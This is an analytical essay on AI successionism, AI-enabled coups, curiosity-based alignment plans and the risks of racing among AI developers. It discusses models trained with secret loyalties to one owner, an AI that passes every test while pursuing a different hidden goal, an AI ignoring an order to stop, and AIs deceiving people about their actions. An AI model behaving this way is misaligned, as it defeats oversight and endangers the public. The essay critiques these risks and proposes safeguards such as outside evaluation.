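The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants developers to create a "worthy successor" to humanity, an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself", as quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised about this idea. Many successionists think AIs could become our moral superiors, and so consider it wrong to restrain them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that AI could instead remain a tool that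 helps people flourish.

Faggella's standard is hard to meet. The AI in Soares's parable, which fills galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches, would be our successor, but hardly anyone would call it a worthy one. Someone who wants a worthy successor needs a reliable way to choose and check an AI's values, so they have as much reason to fear haste as someone who wants humans to stay in charge. Knowing exactly what to check for would also help, but Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes Faggella's central value, "potentia", to mean something like the spark of life, which would be difficult to test before a handover.

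Google co-founder Larry Page is the most powerful person whom others have linked to successionism, but the evidence is second-hand. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay that relies on the book *Life 3.0*. In that account, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought restraining it would be wrong. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's April 2026 testimony, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk dates the quarrel to 2015, but a biography cited in Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* puts it in 2013. The accounts agree on the gist, but people may not describe an opponent's view fairly.

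Some AI leaders hope to merge with AI instead of giving way to it. In a 2017 blog post, which Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes, Altman guessed that humans would either be the "biological bootloader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system) for digital intelligence and fade away, or find a way to merge with it. Truthdig interprets this as a plan for human extinction, but Altman's examples of merging ranged from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term "AI successionism" hides a larger group, who reject replacement by AI but want transformed versions of humans to take over. For everyone else, the main question is whether they could refuse. A person who becomes digital is governing their own life only if they choose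 it freely, which they can't do if others have left them no room to live otherwise.

The *Wall Street Journal* essay calls indifference to replacement a niche position in AI. Resignation to it may be more common. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that he didn't prefer permanent disempowerment but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. One conversation can't show how many people agree with him. But a developer who thinks this way may do as little to keep humans in control as one who welcomes their replacement.

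A successionist could make a race more dangerous even from second place. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, suppose two teams value a rival's safe success at half of their own, and the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability. The leader can take 60% of the possible precautions before its rival has reason to overtake. Now suppose the runner-up thinks a disaster is no worse than a rival's safe success, because some AI inherits the future either way. It loses nothing by risking a disaster, so it will overtake whenever it can. This limits the leader to 30% of the precautions and raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%, even though the leader's own aims are ordinary.

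### Rulers who no longer need other people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Rulers have always needed soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the state and workers to fund it, and they lose power if enough of these people refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do this work would make their cooperation unnecessary.

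Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does so is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Real people influence one another, so their refusals aren't independent, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to keep together.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways to get such help. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AIs that are openly loyal to one person. A developer might train a secret loyalty into a model that the army and government later adopt. Or a few people inside a company might keep its most capable system to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

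Better alignment wouldn't remove this danger, and could increase it if alignment just meant obedience. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, and want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties. The plotters also take a risk, because they have to trust an AI with the police and the army, and if it turns out to be misaligned, it will already control both.

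A selfish ruler whose AI can expand into space would need to give up very little to leave something for the rest of us. A billionth of the roughly 17 billion reachable galaxies is 17 galaxies. At a hundred billion stars each, that is more than 200 stars for every person alive. Christiano's argument about slight kindness is also stronger for this ruler than for an AI, because the ruler is human and we know that most humans care a little about others.

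But people who seize power may be less kind than most, and past generosity may be a poor guide to what they would do. *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Davidson, suggests that countries have empowered their citizens partly because they needed them, and that AI could remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues suggest much the same.

Oil states offer a partial comparison, since a government with enough oil money needs less from its people. Such governments differ in how much they share. Kuwait has used its oil wealth to give citizens free healthcare and education, while in Equatorial Guinea the ruling family grew rich and much of the population stayed poor. Kuwait is also much less generous to the foreign workers who make up most of its population than to its citizens, and a ruler with AI might likewise look after one nation and neglect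 the others.

Sharing requires the largest sacrifice at the start, when the ruler has only the Earth and may still face rivals. Some rulers would also want other people to stay poor, even if relieving their poverty took almost nothing, because they enjoy being far above others or hate a particular group. On balance, an ordinary selfish ruler in secure control would probably let most people live, and might let them live well. The ruler is less likely to let them govern themselves, because people with power of their own could become a threat.

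### An AI that finds people interesting

Musk founded his AI company, xAI, in 2023 to understand the universe. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because humanity is "much more interesting than not-humanity", as the design magazine Dezeen quotes him. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

In February 2026 Musk gave Patel a fuller version of the argument. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to know how humanity develops, which it can't learn if it kills us. Eliminating people would free only enough resources for a few more robots, much like those it already had, and it would lose all the information humanity might have produced. Musk didn't claim that this was certain to work. He also doesn't expect people to be in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they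 are, so in his best case people survive and keep a reserved share but don't control the long-term future.

Musk is right that killing people would gain the AI very little, but the useful comparison is between people as they are and the most interesting thing the AI could make from the same resources. Patel suggested to him that humans are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that an AI would want variety as well as numbers. But thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that an AI could get variety by making its robots different from one another. He adds that the easiest way for an AI to know humanity's future would be to keep humanity from progressing at all.

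An AI could also be curious about people without respecting what they want. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest. It might also lose interest in people. If it learned half as much from each century of human history as from the one before, then after 3,000 years it would learn only about a billionth as much from a century as it did at the start.

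Musk compared our future to that of chimpanzees, which humans could exterminate but have chosen to protect in reserves. But scientists who found chimpanzees interesting kept them in laboratories for experiments. People created the reserves largely because they cared about the animals, so the example supports Christiano's hopes for slight kindness better than the hope that a curious AI would protect us.

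A commitment to truth similarly doesn't guarantee good motives. Patel noted that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries while working for terrible governments. An AI could likewise understand physics perfectly and still deceive people about what it was doing. Musk replied that a design has to work when tested against reality, but testing an engine this way doesn't reveal its designer's motives.

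Developers might also fail to produce the kind of curiosity they intended. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that passes every test by exploring jungles and distant moons, but whose real goal is to know the position of every atom in the Solar System. The easiest way to achieve that might be to empty the Solar System. An obedient AI can be told to become curious and later told to stop, but an AI built to be curious above all may ignore the order to stop. Obedience avoids Musk's problem but brings back Davidson's, because somebody has to give the orders.

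In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (quoted in Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). Many readers concluded that he wanted AI to replace humanity. Eight months earlier he had told Patel that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". Before the post, Thezvi judged that Musk wasn't quite a successionist, since he would prefer humans to survive, but didn't seem very upset at the prospect that they won't.

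### One winner or several

Fear of another developer's aims can bring new developers into a race. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist, though OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he was simply bitter about losing a power struggle there. Fortune (2023) reported that when he started xAI, he said spectators don't get to decide the outcome. By his own account, his distrust of other developers helped create two more competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such distrust is a form of enmity, which makes every team less careful.

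Haste also gives outsiders less time to find out what goals a developer has trained into its AI. Fortune (2025) wrote that Musk had put speed ahead of safety while xAI was catching up with its rivals. That July, xAI's chatbot Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on a public website, where anyone could see the problem. An AI secretly loyal to its owner might show no sign of it until the owner needed that loyalty. Evaluators would probably have to examine the training data and the model's internal activity to find it, and a company in a hurry has little reason to allow that.

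Whether several winners are safer than one depends on what a single bad developer can do alone. Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 10% chance of having aims that most people would hate:

| How the race ends | What it takes to cause disaster | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, chosen at random, wins outright | The winner has bad aims | 10% |
| All five end up equally strong | At least three have bad aims and together overrule the rest | 0.9% |
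| All five end up equally strong | At least one has bad aims and can do irreversible harm alone | 41% |

Strong rivals help protect people from a group that wants to rule, because it has to overcome everyone who resists. They offer less protection against a developer willing to destroy humanity, who might need only one engineered disease. Most successionists don't want to destroy humanity, and Sutton himself prefers decentralised cooperation to centralised control. Astral Codex Ten predicts that a world of many AIs, each following different people's orders, would allow more freedom than a world built around one goal.

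The balance may not last. If AI speeds up the building of its successors, a lead of a few months could become decisive, leaving the other four developers unable to check the winner. Letting democracies lead doesn't solve this, because a few people inside a democracy could still keep the AI for themselves.

Adding developers to preserve the balance would also speed up the race and, in Gan's model, make it more likely to end in catastrophe. Merging them all into one project would end the race but give a few people the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. A common rule on speed would avoid some of this trade-off, since several developers could stay level without racing. If governments still chose a single project, they could reduce the danger by giving courts, legislatures and outside evaluators their own access to its best systems, so that no one person could secretly direct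 those systems.
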